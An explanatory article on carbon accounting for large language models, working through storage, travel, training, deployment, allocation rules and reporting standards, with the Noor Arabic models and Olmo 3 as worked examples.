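# Carbon accounting over the whole life of a large language model: data storage, travel, training and deployment

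## What a carbon account of a language model counts

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing, which lets it answer questions, translate or write code. Building such a model and running it for the public takes electricity, machines and people, all of which cause greenhouse gas emissions. A carbon account adds up these emissions. A whole-lifecycle account covers the stages from collecting the text to answering users. Most published figures cover far less, usually just the electricity for the computation that produced the released model.

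Different people want such an account for different reasons. In *Evaluation of ML Resource Utilization Requires Model Life Cycle Assessment*, Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026) consider developers, who may want to know the footprint of making a whole family of models, and users, who care more about the footprint of a batch of queries. Governments and power companies need figures they can trust before they build generating capacity for data centres. It also helps to count the stages together, because a saving in one can increase resource use in another. For example, a "reasoning" model, which writes out long intermediate steps before it answers, uses more electricity per answer to reach results that might otherwise have needed extra training.

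A carbon account of a language model counts emissions from several sources, listed here in roughly the order a project reaches them. The team downloads text, cleans it and stores it on disks that draw power day and night. Staff use laptops and fly to meetings throughout the project. Engineers run many small computations, some of which fail, to choose the model's design and settings; this is called development compute. The final training run is the run or runs that produce the released model. In deployment, computers run the finished model for its users. Manufacturing the hardware also produces emissions, but these occur before the project switches on its first processor, and an accountant can only assign the project a share of them.

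Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré (2026) use a different list in *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model*. It comes from a French reference document and has seven phases: data, design, training, validation, deployment, use and end of life. Travel is not one of them, and Léobet and colleagues leave out all staff activity because they lacked data.

### The terms

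Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide for the US Congress, gives the example of "unbelievable", which may split into "un", "believe" and "able". Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. The amount of calculation in training grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so these two quantities give a first idea of training's carbon emissions.

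Pretraining is the long first phase, in which the model learns to predict the next token across the whole body of training text. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions or to reason. Inference means running a trained model to produce output, as a chatbot does for every reply.

Nearly all of this work runs on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. A GPU-hour, the unit of machine time, is one GPU in use for one hour, so 100 GPUs working for ten hours use 1,000 GPU-hours. Energy is measured in kilowatt-hours (kWh). A device drawing 1,000 watts uses one kilowatt-hour in an hour, and 1,000 kilowatt-hours make a megawatt-hour (MWh).

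Carbon dioxide is not the only greenhouse gas, so accounts use carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), the mass of carbon dioxide that would warm the climate as much as a given mix of gases, usually over a hundred years. Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union, calculates it by multiplying the tonnes of each gas by that gas's global warming potential, its warming effect relative to carbon dioxide. For example, the cooling plant that Léobet and colleagues studied leaks 14 kg a year of a refrigerant with a global warming potential of 1,430, which is about 20 tonnes of CO2e. Their paper gives 15 tonnes, which looks like a mistake.

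Carbon intensity is the grams of CO2e emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity, and it depends above all on how the electricity is generated. The International Energy Agency (IEA) puts the world average for 2025 at 435 grams, counting only carbon dioxide. For France, where nuclear power dominates, Léobet and colleagues use 21.7 grams of CO2e for 2024, a twentieth of that. A company that has contracted for wind power may want to use the wind farm's intensity instead of the grid's, which can change its account substantially.

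Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.5, every kilowatt-hour used for computing requires another half a kilowatt-hour for cooling, power conversion and other overhead. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) reports an average PUE of 1.52 in a 2026 industry survey, or 1.36 when sites are weighted by size. New sites often report 1.3 or lower.

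All emissions in the account are either operational or embodied. Operational emissions come from the electricity that runs the equipment for training or inference. Embodied emissions come from making the equipment and buildings, and accountants spread them over the working life of each. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025), a literature review, also counts emissions from end-of-life disposal as embodied.

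### The basic equation

For anything that runs on electricity, one equation does most of the work:

emissions = equipment energy × PUE × carbon intensity

Suppose a team trains a model on 100 GPUs for 1,000 hours (about six weeks), or 100,000 GPU-hours. If each GPU, with its share of the server around it, draws half a kilowatt, the equipment uses 50,000 kWh. A PUE of 1.5 raises this to 75,000 kWh for the whole data centre. At 400 grams of CO2e per kWh, the emissions are 30 tonnes of CO2e.

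Because the equation only multiplies, the result changes in proportion to any factor. The same job in a data centre with a PUE of 1.2 emits 24 tonnes. With the first data centre's PUE but a grid with a carbon intensity of 40 grams, the job emits 3 tonnes. Better cooling cannot realistically cut emissions by nearly as much, since PUE cannot fall below 1 and carbon intensity varies twentyfold between places.

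The first factor should cover everything inside the server, but the convenient measurement covers only the GPU. Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, logged GPU power at intervals of less than a second while they built an earlier generation of the OLMo models. They call their totals a lower bound because the other components are missing. For the successor family Olmo 3, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, multiplied GPU energy by 1.74 to cover the rest of the computing equipment, and then by the PUE. Some of the apparent growth between the two accounts therefore comes from the change of method.

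The equation is not used for flights or manufacturing. An aircraft burns kerosene, so there are no kilowatt-hours to multiply, and the accountant adds a ready-made figure in CO2e instead. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) gives 1.2 tonnes for one passenger's round trip between San Francisco and New York. Ten such trips would add 12 tonnes to the 30 in the example.

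Carbon accounts also enter manufacturing as a mass of CO2e per machine, because the buyer of a chip seldom knows how much electricity the factory used or which grid it came from. In the 2025 OLMo account, Morrison and colleagues assumed 3,700 kg for a server with eight GPUs, or 463 kg per GPU, and a working life of four years. Four years is about 35,000 hours, so manufacturing adds 13 grams per GPU-hour. For the 100,000 GPU-hours in the example, it would add 1.3 tonnes.

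Neither of these additions shrinks when the team moves to a cleaner grid. At 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, electricity makes up 30 of the example's 43.3 tonnes, or 69%. At 40 grams it makes up 3 of 16.3 tonnes, and the ten plane tickets account for nearly three quarters of the total, even though the amount of flying is the same. Differences in grid carbon intensity explain much of the disagreement between published accounts about which source matters most.

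### Estimates of training alone

The first widely read figures came from Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*. They ran several language models for up to a day each, sampled the power that the processors drew, and scaled the result up to the training times in the original papers. Then they applied a PUE of 1.58 and the average carbon intensity of the US grid. They estimated that training BERT, a Google model with 110 million parameters, emitted 1,438 pounds (about 650 kg) of CO2e. Their most famous figure, 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes), was for a neural architecture search, in which a program automatically tries out many model designs, but the popular press mistook it for the emissions from training one model.

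Strubell and colleagues did look beyond single training runs. They went through the logs of one of their own projects, a program for analysing sentence grammar, and found 4,789 jobs over six months. Training such a program once produced 39 pounds of CO2e. With tuning and experimentation, the total was 78,468 pounds, about two thousand times as much. It is a little odd that so few later studies followed up the part of the paper on development. As late as 2025, Morrison and colleagues described their estimate of development emissions as, to their knowledge, the first for a large language model.

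Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, had measured data for their company's models and figures from OpenAI for GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model of 2020. GPT-3 trained for 14.8 days on 10,000 GPUs, each drawing 330 watts including its share of the server, with a PUE of 1.10. The basic equation gives roughly 1,290 MWh and, at the US average of 429 grams per kWh, about 553 tonnes; the published figures are 1,287 MWh and 552 tonnes. Patterson and colleagues also recalculated the emissions of the architecture search and got 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than the 2019 estimate. Part of the gap came from Google's efficient hardware and data centre. The larger part arose because Strubell and colleagues had mistakenly assumed that the search trained its candidate designs at full size, when it had tested them on a small stand-in task. Patterson and colleagues concluded that developers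 should measure and publish energy use and emissions at the time of training, because outsiders cannot reliably reconstruct a run afterwards.

They left out manufacturing, and they left out inference because training is "more isolated and thus easier to investigate". That is a fair reason for a first study, but it doesn't show that the rest is small, and they didn't claim it did. They cite industry estimates that inference makes up 80 to 90% of machine-learning computing, and they show why this matters with an example in which training takes 10 units of energy and serving users takes 90. A new model that needs twice the training energy but 20% less energy to serve uses 20 plus 72, or 92 units instead of 100. An account of training alone would show the new model using twice as much energy, even though it uses less in total.

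The habit of counting only training persisted. Meta reported electricity use and emissions for training its final Llama models, and Google's Gemma team gave a single total for pretraining. Many developers publish nothing. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) estimates that training the mainstream models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, emitted between 10,000 and 100,000 tonnes of CO2e in total. This estimate also covers only training, though the paper notes that a complete assessment would include hardware manufacturing, research and experimentation, and inference at the scale of real use.

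The clearest example of how much a final-run figure can miss is Olmo 3, a model family from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Morrison and colleagues attribute 647 of about 4,251 tonnes of CO2e, or 15%, to the final training runs. Their total excludes deployment.

When training figures leave out the hardware, a laboratory that replaces its GPUs with more efficient ones will use less electricity per calculation, but the emissions from making the new machines will not be counted. In *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025) call this impact shifting, and argue for counting hardware over its entire life for that reason.

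### Noor, the running example

Noor is a family of Arabic language models that the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the company LightOn in Paris planned to build. The best Arabic text generator at the time had 1.5 billion parameters. Noor was to have four models, with 13 billion, 6.7 billion, 2.7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters (the paper's tables give 1.3 billion for the smallest). All four trained on a dataset of 150 billion tokens, partly drawn from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The carbon account covers six months of work by six full-time scientists, half of them in France and half in the United Arab Emirates.

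Lakim, Almazrouei and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor*, put the project's total at 36.5 tonnes of CO2e. Training the models accounts for 65% of this, international flights for 18%, data storage for 12% and small-scale research and development for 4%.

Noor is a good worked example because the project was small and the paper gives most of the inputs, from the terabytes on disk to the number of plane tickets. Readers can therefore redo the sums, though some results differ slightly from the printed figures. Carbon accounts of language models rarely include flights. Lakim and colleagues took the idea of counting a whole project's emissions from astrophysics, where a team had done the same for a neutrino observatory. The project also spanned several countries whose grids differ enormously in carbon intensity, with storage in Bahrain, experiments in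 Luxembourg and most of the training in the Emirates.

The account leaves out emissions from making the hardware, because Lakim and colleagues found few figures for them and the main manufacturers published none. It gives only a forecast for inference, which is not included in the 36.5 tonnes, because nobody had yet deployed the models.

The figures are also old, because the paper dates from a workshop in May 2022, although it was posted to a preprint server in October 2026. They describe GPUs, grids and working habits from before ChatGPT. The account leaves out post-training, which now takes several stages and a great deal of experimentation. The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, about two and a half times as many as Noor's largest, but Olmo 3 caused well over a hundred times the emissions.

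## Setting the boundary, the unit and the electricity factor

Noor and Olmo 3 can be compared only roughly, because only Noor's account includes flights and only Olmo 3's includes the hardware. Before measuring, anyone preparing a carbon account must choose which activities to include (the system boundary), which unit to report the result per (the functional unit), and which carbon intensity to apply to the electricity.

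### What each account includes

The table compares the boundaries of six accounts, two of which cover models not yet introduced. BLOOM is a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters. The BigScience research workshop trained it on Jean Zay, the French public supercomputer later used to train Lucie 7B. *BLOOM* (2022) covers manufacturing, intermediate training runs and a test deployment as well as the final training run. Mistral Large 2 is a commercial model, and its figures come from Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025). "Separate" marks a source whose estimate is not part of the account's main total, and a dash marks a source the account does not list.

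| Source | Noor (2022) | BLOOM (2022) | OLMo (2025) | Olmo 3 (2026) | Mistral Large 2 (2025) | Lucie 7B (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data storage | yes | – | – | – | – | yes |
| Data processing or generation | yes | – | – | yes | – | separate |
| Laptops and flights | yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Development compute | yes | separate | yes | yes | – | – |
| Final training run | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
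| Post-training | – | – | – | yes | – | – |
| Hardware manufacturing | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Deployment | separate | separate | separate | – | yes | – |

Two accounts with a "yes" in the same row may still count different things. For hardware, Morrison and colleagues count GPU servers. Léobet and colleagues also count disks, power supply equipment and cooling plant, and follow all of it to disposal. They leave out the building, which is over fifty years old, because they regard its construction emissions as already written off.

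Lucie's carbon account also includes no credit for waste heat. Jean Zay sends about 6,500 MWh of heat a year into a district heating network, roughly what 1,500 new homes need, and some of it may replace fossil fuel. The accounting method leaves these avoided emissions outside the boundary. That is safer for a comparison, since subtracting them would require guessing what the homes would otherwise have burned.

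Missing data explains many of the omissions, but others depend on which emissions the developer is considered responsible for. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on any machine, so Léobet and colleagues count only what the Lucie consortium controls. This is reasonable, but it means accounts of open models tend to stop before anyone uses the model.

Pachot and Petit (2026), in *Transparent Screening for LLM Inference and Training Impacts*, built an estimator for software teams that counts only inference. They argue that adding training and manufacturing would make the meaning of the result less clear, because the published evidence for inference is better structured.

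Léobet and colleagues exclude users' phones and laptops, as does Mistral AI. According to French government figures that Léobet and colleagues cite, devices caused about 79% of the country's digital emissions in 2020, data centres 16% and networks 5%. Those shares cover everything people do with their devices, and most chatbot users would own a phone anyway, so the figures are weak evidence about one model's footprint. But nobody has shown that the excluded device emissions are small.

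### Scopes 1, 2 and 3

Company accounts instead sort emissions into three scopes defined by the Greenhouse Gas Protocol (GHG Protocol), a body whose standards many companies use. Scope 1 covers direct emissions from things the company owns or controls, such as boilers and vehicles. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity, steam, heat and cooling that the company buys and uses. Scope 3 covers all other emissions from its supply chain and the use of its products.

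For a laboratory with its own data centre, Scope 1 emissions are usually small. At Jean Zay, they come from leaking refrigerant and about 900 litres of diesel a year for emergency generators. A laboratory that ran its own gas turbines would have far more. Scope 2 covers the electricity for storage, experiments, training and inference. Scope 3 covers manufacturing, flights, rented computing and the emissions of outsiders who download and run the model.

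The scope of the same electricity depends on which company is reporting it. Noor's data sat on Amazon's servers in Bahrain. Amazon buys the power for those servers and reports it in Scope 2, but for the Noor project it belongs in Scope 3. Most of the training ran on the project's own cluster in the Emirates, so that electricity is Scope 2 for the project. Lakim and colleagues do not use the scopes, but their figures can be divided that way. Of the 59.1 MWh total, about 40.5 MWh (the cluster and the laptops) would fall in Scope 2 and 18.7 MWh (Amazon, Google and the MeluXina supercomputer in Luxembourg) in Scope 3. If the team had rented a cluster for training, almost all of its Scope 2 electricity would have moved to Scope 3 and the total would have stayed the same.

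Electricity used by hosted machines is harder to assign to a scope. Morrison and colleagues classed the electricity in the 2025 OLMo account as Scope 2, although outside companies run the data centres. If the host controls the machines and buys the power, the electricity belongs in the institute's Scope 3.

The GHG Protocol accepts this overlap because the provider and the customer can both act to reduce the emissions. But adding Amazon's Scope 2 emissions to its customers' Scope 3 emissions counts the same electricity twice. Omission is a larger risk, because the GHG Protocol's corporate standard makes Scope 3 optional. A laboratory that rents all its computers can therefore publish a Scope 1 and 2 total that leaves out almost all of its AI emissions. A project account avoids both problems by counting each kilowatt-hour once, regardless of who pays for it.

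### The functional unit

Lakim and colleagues report Noor's footprint per project. Léobet and colleagues use two units: the whole Lucie training campaign, and one hour of heavy computing on one Nvidia H100 GPU, including its share of storage, cooling and manufacturing. The hourly rate is useful for planning jobs at the same centre, but it does not transfer well to other machines. For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues generated training text on AMD processors that drew about 200 watts each, compared with roughly 600 watts for an H100 doing similar work. They warn that AMD hours and H100 hours are not directly comparable, although their summary table adds them together.

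Deployment figures usually come per response or per request. Mistral AI's unit is a response of 400 tokens. Pachot and Petit use a standard request with 1,000 tokens of input and 550 of output, and they give output tokens more weight because generating text takes more work than reading it:

weighted tokens = input tokens + 1.8 × output tokens

The standard request has 1,990 weighted tokens. In Pachot and Petit's central estimate, energy rises with this number to the power of 0.92. If a user attaches a long document that brings the input to 10,000 tokens, and the answer stays the same length, the weighted number rises 5.5 times and the energy about 4.8 times. The exponent of 0.92 and the weight of 1.8 on output tokens are working assumptions, not measurements, but they illustrate why a figure per request means little without the token counts of both the prompt and the response. Mistral AI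 gives the length of the response but not of the prompt.

Figures per token are hard to compare across models because models split text differently. A model that breaks Arabic words into many small pieces could show low emissions per token but high emissions per page. None of these units reflects the quality of the answer. Léobet and colleagues decline to rank Lucie against Meta's Llama 2 7B partly because the two models differ in training text and target performance. A unit such as "one task completed correctly" would be fairer, but none of the six accounts uses one.

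Including training in the footprint of each response requires dividing the training emissions by the number of responses over the model's life, which nobody knows in advance. Noor's 36.5 tonnes would add 3.65 grams to each of ten million responses, or 0.04 grams to each of a billion. Mistral AI avoids having to estimate this number by reporting the marginal footprint of a response, which is the extra emissions from one more response.

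Mistral AI's other headline figure is less clear because the company presents it as the footprint of training Mistral Large 2, but it also covers 18 months of use. The company proposes that developers could be required to publish the impact of training and the marginal impact of inference, and that disclosing inference's share of the total should be optional. An outsider would need that share to separate training from use in Mistral AI's own figure.

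### Dividing shared work

Few sources of emissions serve only one model, so an accountant needs an allocation rule, which is a way of dividing emissions among the activities that share a source. ISO 14044, an international standard for life cycle assessment, ranks the options. The accountant should first try to avoid dividing emissions, for example by splitting a process into parts that each serve one product. If that isn't possible, the accountant should divide them according to a physical relationship, or, if that isn't possible either, according to another relationship, such as economic value.

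A physical allocation rule suits shared clusters. Léobet and colleagues put the yearly emissions of Jean Zay's H100 section at 417.5 tonnes, including manufacturing, and divided them by the 11.39 million GPU-hours its users consumed, which gives 36.7 grams per GPU-hour. Lucie used 574,564 GPU-hours, so its share is 21.1 tonnes. Dividing instead by the 12.75 million GPU-hours the section could have supplied would have given Lucie 18.8 tonnes. The 2.3-tonne difference is Lucie's share of the emissions from idle GPU time. Assigning these emissions to users, as Léobet and colleagues do, has the advantage that the users' shares add up to the section's total.

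A reusable dataset has no such natural divisor. Noor's team filtered web pages in 48 languages but needed only one of those languages. Lakim and colleagues assigned the full 2.35 MWh to Noor but pointed out that later projects could share it. If Noor took only a quarter and the later projects never happened, three quarters of the emissions would go uncounted. The same electricity would be counted several times if later projects also assigned themselves the full amount. Assigning all of it to the first user, and telling later users so, is crude but guards against both errors.

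Lakim and colleagues also counted the filtering as research and development, where it makes up 0.96 of the 1.61 tonnes. Counting it as data instead would lower research and development's published share of Noor's footprint from 4% to 2% and raise data's share from 12% to 14%.

The hardest case is a base model with several variants. Final training of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base emitted 503 tonnes. Two variants were built on it. Instruct, which follows instructions, added 2 tonnes, and Think, which reasons at length, added 33. The footprint of Instruct is 505 tonnes if it includes all of the base's emissions, 253 if it includes half, and 2 if it includes none. If both variants include all of them, their footprints add up to 1,040 tonnes, but the real total is 537. Outside developers who adapt the model and copy the base figure into their own accounts would count those 503 tonnes again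 each time. Morrison and colleagues publish the base and the variants as separate lines, so readers can choose their own rule. That seems better than any single rule, at least while nobody knows how many variants a base will have.

### Average, hourly and marginal carbon intensity

The usual electricity factor is a yearly average, which still requires choosing a grid. *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on its first Llama models, applied the US average of 385 grams per kilowatt-hour to every model in its comparison, wherever the model had trained. With the factors for their own grids, BLOOM comes to 27 tonnes (at 57 grams) and OPT, an earlier Meta model, to 82 tonnes (at 231 grams). These figures imply that BLOOM used about 474 MWh and OPT 355 MWh. At 385 grams, BLOOM comes to about 182 tonnes and OPT to 137, so BLOOM now has the higher total. A common factor allows a fair comparison of electricity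 use, as kilowatt-hours would, but it doesn't estimate what BLOOM emitted.

Meta then changed its method. Morrison and colleagues found that the Llama 2 report gave no carbon intensity and that the Llama 3 report used a regional one, so the emissions of the three generations are not comparable.

Electricity factors also go out of date. BLOOM and Lucie were trained at the same computing centre, but BLOOM's factor is 57 grams per kilowatt-hour and Lucie's, for 2024, is 21.7. Some of the difference may come from the data source rather than cleaner power. Using the French grid operator's 2025 figure of 19.6 grams would lower the calculated yearly emissions of Jean Zay's H100 section by about 22 tonnes, with no change in the machines.

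It is easy to apply one site's factors to another by mistake. Morrison and colleagues attribute 675 tonnes, 16% of the Olmo 3 total, to the text they generated for the model on Frontier, a supercomputer in Tennessee. Multiplying 4.87 million hours by 0.2 kW, by 2.088 for overhead and by 0.332 kg per kilowatt-hour gives exactly 675 tonnes, but the overhead and the carbon intensity are those of the cluster in Texas.

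An hourly factor changes through the day with the grid's power sources, such as when the sun sets or the wind drops. For a training run that draws steady power for months, it gives nearly the same result as the yearly average, because the run covers both cleaner and dirtier hours. It matters more for short experiments, which a team can move to cleaner hours. GHG Protocol's *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation* proposes that companies give location priority over time, so they should prefer a local yearly factor to a national hourly one. It also proposes that they prefer factors that include imported and exported power.

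Marginal carbon intensity measures how much emissions would fall, per kilowatt-hour, if the job did not run. Suppose a grid averages 50 grams per kilowatt-hour, but a gas plant emitting 450 grams per kilowatt-hour increases its output when demand rises. A job of 100 MWh then has average emissions of 5 tonnes and marginal emissions of 45 tonnes. The average is right for dividing a grid's emissions among its users, because shares based on it add up to the total and shares based on marginal figures do not. The marginal figure is better for deciding whether or where to run the job, but it is much harder to establish because nobody can observe what the grid would have emitted without the job.

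The GHG Protocol excludes marginal methods from company inventories and is developing separate rules for them. But training has a marginal effect that an average electricity factor hides. Morrison and colleagues recorded GPU power dropping from over 600 watts to just over 100 each time the OLMo 2 training run saved its progress, then rising again. They point out that grids tend to meet such sudden rises in demand with plants that start quickly, mostly coal and gas.

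### Location-based and market-based accounting

All of this assumes that a data centre uses the same electricity as its neighbours. The location-based method makes that assumption and uses the average carbon intensity of the local grid. The market-based method uses the intensity of the power that the company has contracted for. The contract is often a certificate, which a generator issues for each megawatt-hour of clean power and can sell separately from the power itself. A company that uses 1,000 MWh on a grid at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour and buys 1,000 wind certificates has location-based emissions of 400 tonnes and market-based emissions of zero.

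The location-based method reflects the grid that serves the machine and treats every user of that grid alike, but it gives no credit to a company that pays for a new wind farm. Supporters of the market-based method argue that it rewards such purchases and that the demand helps to finance clean power. How well it does so depends on the rules. The current ones, from 2015, are loose enough to let a building in California cover its electricity use at night with certificates for power generated in Texas during the day.

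Renewable energy certificates also allow double counting. For example, suppose a grid supplies 40 MWh of wind power and 60 MWh of gas power at 400 grams per kWh. It emits 24 tonnes, an average of 240 grams per kWh. Company A uses 40 MWh, buys all the wind certificates and reports zero emissions. Company B uses 60 MWh, applies the grid average and reports 14.4 tonnes. Neither company reports the remaining 9.6 tonnes, because both counted the wind power. To prevent this, B should use the residual mix, which is the average for the power left after removing what has been claimed. In this case it is 400 grams per kWh, so B reports all 24 tonnes. However, many grids have no published residual mix.

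Carbon accounts of models sometimes mix location-based and market-based methods. The 2025 OLMo account generally uses local factors, but it counts one 149 MWh training run as zero emissions because the Finnish supercomputer LUMI runs on hydroelectric power. If that power reaches LUMI over the public grid under a contract, the zero is a market-based figure. Mistral AI recommends the location-based method for future studies of models. That method is better for comparing models, because with market-based figures a developer could lower a model's reported emissions without changing the model, the hardware or the location. A market-based figure is still useful alongside it as a record of the electricity the company bought.

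The GHG Protocol has been revising its Scope 2 rules since 2022. It proposed keeping both methods but requiring large companies to match their certificates to their consumption hour by hour, and accepting only power that could plausibly reach the user. Where no residual mix exists, companies would have to use a factor for fossil power. The consultation ran from October 2025 to January 2026 and drew nearly 1,100 responses. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) reports low support for hourly matching, especially among companies and industry groups. Some respondents objected that the market-based method records purchases, which need no physical link to consumption, and that stricter rules would deter voluntary buyers. Others wanted the rules to go further and accept only newer clean plants. Companies, industry groups and consultants made up 62% of respondents,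 so the low support partly reflects who would bear the cost.

In July 2026 the GHG Protocol's standards board asked for further work on several market-based approaches instead of choosing one. Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026) reported that a second consultation would follow later that year and the final standard in 2027. Until then the 2015 rules, which use yearly matching, apply.

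Hourly figures may become available sooner through corporate climate standards. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which checks companies' climate targets, finished a new version of its net-zero standard in June 2026 (Holder, 2026, *'We think this is the sweet spot'*). The SBTi's new requirements will make major electricity users disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation in each hour (Wright, 2026, *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs*). Google already tracks its clean energy by the hour with time-stamped certificates (Stauffer, 2026, *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy*).

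### Standards and legal duties

ISO 14040 and ISO 14044, the general standards for life cycle assessment, date from 2006, with later amendments. They are voluntary and apply to all kinds of products. Anyone following them must define the study's goal and boundary, list the flows of energy and materials, convert them into impacts, and interpret the result. Independent experts must review any study used to claim publicly that one product is better than a competitor's. The standards don't fix a boundary or a unit for language models, so Mistral AI can state on the same page that its study complies with them and that no standards exist for the environmental accounting of language models. Two outside consultancies reviewed that study. Léobet and colleagues describe theirs as consistent with the ISO standards in spirit, but not yet fully reviewed.

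In 2024, the French standards body AFNOR published AFNOR SPEC 2314, a voluntary reference for "frugal" AI. Léobet and colleagues take their seven phases from it, and Mistral AI also followed it. The reference prescribes two high-priority and four medium-priority indicators, so that an account covers more than carbon. Léobet and colleagues keep climate change, water, and the depletion of minerals and metals, and leave ocean acidification, fine particles and ionising radiation for a later version.

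The Software Carbon Intensity specification, from the industry group Green Software Foundation, became an international standard in 2024 as ISO/IEC 21031. It defines a rate:

software carbon intensity = (energy × carbon intensity + embodied emissions) / functional unit

Lucie's figure of 36.7 grams per GPU-hour has the same form. A company cannot lower its score by buying offsets or renewable certificates, so the specification aligns with location-based accounting. The foundation has also written a version for AI, with separate scores for model providers and users.

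Of the laws discussed here, only the European Union's AI Act applies to individual models. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that includes the model's energy consumption, which they may estimate from the computing resources used if they do not know it. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, older models have until August 2027, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Developers must give the documentation to the authorities on request but need not publish it, and the duty covers energy but not carbon intensity or manufacturing. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk, so Lucie, an open model outside that category, would not have needed an energy figure.

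Other legal duties apply to companies as a whole. The European reporting standards require both location-based and market-based Scope 2 figures, while the international IFRS standards require only location-based ones, according to the GHG Protocol's overview of these rules. California's SB 253 requires companies that do business in the state and have revenue above a billion dollars to report their emissions, including Scope 3 later. The state's Air Resources Board modified the detailed regulation in July 2026, when it was still a proposal, according to WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026). A developer can meet all of these duties without publishing a figure for any single model.

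## Data storage, transfer and processing

A language model project uses electricity for its data before any training starts, and continues to use it for as long as the files exist. The total has three parts:

data energy = (terabytes stored × watts per terabyte × hours) + (terabytes moved × energy per terabyte) + (processor power × hours × PUE)

The accountant separately counts the electricity used by the drives that hold text and model files, the network equipment that carries files between sites, and the processors that clean the text. The accountant then multiplies each amount by the carbon intensity of the grid that supplies it.

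Watts per terabyte is the easiest input to misuse, because some published values include cooling and backup copies and others don't. Lakim and colleagues use 11.3 watts per terabyte for Noor, or 99 kWh per terabyte a year, which already includes both. Multiplying that by a PUE of 1.6 and by two for backup copies would give 36 watts, more than three times the correct figure.

### Noor's storage and transfers

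Common Crawl publishes its web archive in dumps of about 10 TB. Noor's team downloaded 21 of them, filtered each one and deleted the original after about a day. Filtering left about 1.2 TB per dump, or 25 TB in all, which the team kept for six months along with 2 TB of text from selected sources.

The team also kept checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model saved during training. A checkpoint of the largest Noor model takes up 208 GB, eight times as much as the finished weights, because it also holds the numbers needed to resume training. The team saved a checkpoint every 10 billion tokens, which made 15 for each of the four models, and together they take up 5.7 TB.

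Recomputing each line from these inputs gives:

| Item | Amount | Time stored | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw web dumps | 210 TB | 1 day each | 57 kWh |
| Filtered web text | 25 TB | 6 months | 1,237 kWh |
| Selected sources | 2 TB | 6 months | 99 kWh |
| Checkpoints | 5.7 TB | 6 months | 282 kWh |
| Transfers | 277.4 TB | – | 1,770 kWh |
| Total | | | 3,445 kWh |

The transfers include 210 TB of raw dumps, moved once. The filtered text moved twice, to an archive and to the training cluster, which adds 50 TB. The selected sources moved three times and the models twice, for another 17.4 TB. Lakim and colleagues assign 6.38 kWh to each terabyte moved. Web data accounts for about 86% of the total. The checkpoint figure is somewhat too high, since most checkpoints did not exist until training was well under way.

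Lakim and colleagues round the electricity used for storage and transfers to 3.5 MWh. The data was stored in Bahrain, where they put the carbon intensity at 1,188 grams per kilowatt-hour, so the emissions are 4.2 tonnes. At the 56 grams they use for France, the emissions would be 0.2 tonnes. Storage and transfers make up 6% of the project's electricity but 12% of its carbon emissions, because Bahrain's carbon intensity is about twice that of the Emirates, where most of the training ran.

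### Cleaning and tokenising the text

Noor's filtering program removed duplicates, identified the language of each page and scored its quality with a small language model trained on Wikipedia. It ran on 16 servers in the Netherlands, each drawing an estimated 350 watts, for 381 hours. With a PUE of 1.1, this comes to 2.35 MWh. Counting this electricity under data instead of research and development would raise data's share of the project's electricity from 6% to 10%.

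The running time does not quite fit the rest of the account. At the stated average of 24 hours per dump, processing 21 dumps one after another would take 504 hours, and filtering would use 3.1 MWh. The team may have processed some dumps in parallel, or the 24 hours may include downloading.

For Lucie 7B, Léobet and colleagues count only tokenisation, the step that splits cleaned text into tokens. A batch of 120 billion tokens took 20 hours on 40 processor cores, so they estimate 15,333 core-hours for the full 2.3 trillion tokens. At 1.1 grams of CO2e per core-hour, this is about 17 kg (the paper gives 15 kg), or less than a thousandth of Lucie's 21.1 tonnes.

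Preparing text is not always negligible. Noor's filtering took about 293,000 core-hours, 19 times as many as Lucie's tokenisation, though its final dataset was much smaller. Filtering has to process even the text that the team later discards, and scoring a page with a language model takes more computation than splitting it into tokens. Teams that also generate training text with another model, as Olmo 3's developers did, use far more computation still.

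### How old the inputs are

Posani, Paccoia and Moschettini (2018) calculated the figure of 11.3 watts per terabyte in *The carbon footprint of distributed cloud storage*. They used manufacturers' specifications for five storage racks, assumed the racks were full of 8 TB drives, and divided each rack's peak power by its capacity. Then they multiplied by PUE and by the number of copies. The results range from about 5 to 20 watts per terabyte, with an average of 11.3.

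All three authors were affiliated with Cubbit, whose product stores files on small devices in users' homes. The paper compares that product with data centres, so a high figure for data centres favours Cubbit. The calculation can be checked, but it uses peak power, which overstates what a rack draws over six months. *Estimating the carbon footprint of the GRAND Project, a multi-decade astrophysics experiment* (2021), the neutrino observatory account that inspired Noor's, had already used the same 11.3 watts, labelled as peak consumption.

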